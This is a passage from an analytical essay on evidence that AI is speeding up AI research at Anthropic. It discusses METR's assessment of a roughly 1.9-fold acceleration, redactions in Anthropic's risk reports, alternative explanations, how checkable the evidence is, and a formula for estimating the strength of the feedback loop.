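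Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make it harder for others to check METR's work. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries in full, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap and so increase the risks METR worries about. The argument is reasonable, but it applies most strongly to the evidence outsiders would most want to see. Anthropic could still publish how much it spends on running AI for research, for example, without revealing any method. McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis.

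The missing evidence matters most for judging whether a loop can keep going. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, it has little confidence in its conclusion, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

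Anthropic claimed less acceleration publicly than privately, even though a company about to sell shares has a reason to exaggerate how fast it is moving. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

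Anthropic also admitted in August that it had become less confident that its research speedup was less than twofold (Benzinga, 2026). Its most concrete tests had started to saturate, meaning they no longer registered further improvement.

In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold, and a company can cross it while the feedback loop is still well below the point at which it sustains itself.

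### Other explanations for the doubling

Anthropic's compute grew during the year, but it was already growing before October 2025, so more computing power could explain a faster pace only if that growth sped up. With efficiency tripling and training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the calibration gives about 17 ECI points a year. Reaching 32 points through compute alone would require training compute to grow almost 50-fold in a year.

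That is possible over a single year. One training run with ten times the compute expected from the trend would add 15 points and could produce the whole effect without any help from AI researchers. METR had access to the internal figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This may be the most useful result of the assessment, because outsiders could only have guessed. Extra experiment compute or more staff could still be part of the 20% that METR does not attribute to AI.

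Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023. The best explanation of the data was a switch to reasoning models, which brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. Several other curves fitted about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate precisely.

This could inflate METR's comparison. The earlier period ran for 19 months, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model 11 months into it. Suppose progress ran at a speed of 1 before that release and has run at 2.5 since. The average for the earlier period is then about 1.6, so the year after October 2025 looks 1.5 times as fast even though the speed didn't change in October. METR acknowledges a version of this problem when it warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The one-off jump has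 the opposite effect, because it makes the earlier period look faster.

**A single step.** Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was one big step and the pace was otherwise unchanged. A one-time gain of ten points on top of the usual 17 would make that year look 1.6 times as fast, and the next year would return to normal. Scores from unreleased models are the evidence against this. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR got 1.9, mainly by adding newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October. If there had been only one step, models that came after it should have lowered the estimate.

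**Easy-to-grade tasks.** Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are hard to define and grade. Training by trial and error works best where a program can check the answer, so scores on checkable tasks could rise quickly while other abilities improve at the old pace. The effect on the software loop depends on how much of AI research is easy to grade.

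### Who measured it, and who can check

Few of these figures allow an outsider to repeat the measurement. From the easiest to check to the hardest:

| Evidence | Who measured it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' gains in NanoGPT training | METR | The contest is public, so others can repeat the experiment |
| Faster growth in general capability measures | Epoch AI | Many of the scores, by testing the public models again |
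| Growth at Anthropic 1.9 times as fast | METR, from Anthropic's data | The reasoning, but not most of the decisive evidence |
| Tests of research skills | Anthropic | Little, because the tests are internal |
| Eightfold increase in code | Anthropic | Nothing, and more code may not mean more research |
| Four- and twelvefold productivity | Anthropic's staff, about themselves | Nothing, and METR considers such answers weak |

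METR's assessment bears most directly on whether AI is speeding up its own development, and it deserves more weight than anything a laboratory measures by itself. But METR studied only one company, Anthropic, using data that Anthropic chose and produced. The NanoGPT experiment and public scores can be checked, but they are less relevant because the experiment covers one small model and readers can't tell from public scores how much of the effect comes from AI researchers and how much from more chips.

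The calibration gets its most important input from the last row of the table.

### From a doubled rate to the strength of the loop

Anthropic did not hold staff or chips fixed, so a doubled rate doesn't by itself show that the loop has passed the threshold. As in the network model, a loop of strength 0.5 would be enough to double the growth that comes from outside the loop.

One can run this reasoning backwards. If progress has settled at a new pace, outside inputs have kept growing as before, and AI contributed almost nothing in the earlier period, then

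strength of the loop = 1 − 1 / (new pace ÷ old pace)

| New pace compared with the old one | Implied strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 0.23 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 0.29 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 0.47 |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 0.67 |

If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, the central figure falls from 0.47 to 0.38. Both values are near the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply at r = 1. This agreement is mildly encouraging because one estimate comes from benchmark scores and the other from staff opinions, but both have such wide ranges that they could easily have agreed by chance.

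A serious limitation of the formula is that it can't return a strength of 1 or more. It assumes that progress has settled at a steady pace, which never happens in a loop above the threshold. A runaway loop might look harmless in its first year. Suppose the strength is 1.2, but extra research pays off slowly, with λ and β both at 0.3. If outside inputs keep growing at their old rates, capability rises only about 1.3 times as fast as before over the first year, which matches METR's low figure. By the end of that year, it is rising 1.7 times as fast as before and still accelerating.

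So the change in the pace matters more than its level, and some evidence hints that the pace is still increasing. METR says AI's contribution has grown over time, and adding the newest models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. If 1.7 described the first nine months of the year and 1.9 the whole year, the last three months would have averaged about 2.5. But all three numbers lie within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the apparent increase could easily be noise.

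The staff polls are the only published figures that cover two dates. Staff estimated a productivity gain of about 6-fold with Mythos 5 and 12-fold in October. At the faster pace of 32 points a year, the three to four months between the polls correspond to 8 to 11 points. Doubling productivity over that many points is a gain of 6% to 9% per point, which is below the 15% needed at r = 1 and close to the 7.7% needed at r = 2. If staff always overstate their productivity by a factor of three, the exaggeration cancels out when the two polls are compared, but it doesn't if their enthusiasm grows with each new model. And if labour is only a third of research spending, total research input grows by only 2% to 3% per point, which is below the threshold even at r = 2.

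A laboratory could measure the gain per point much more directly. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomized trial to measure how much extra capability adds to productivity. For instance, Anthropic could give half of its research teams a newer model and the other half an older one, then compare their progress. If the models were one point apart, the trial would need to detect a 15% difference. If teams' productivity typically varies by about 50%, detecting that difference reliably would take around 170 teams in each group. If the models were 4.5 points apart, the difference at the threshold would be twofold, and eight or nine teams in each group would be enough. At Anthropic's recent pace, a model 4.5 points behind would be about two months out of date.
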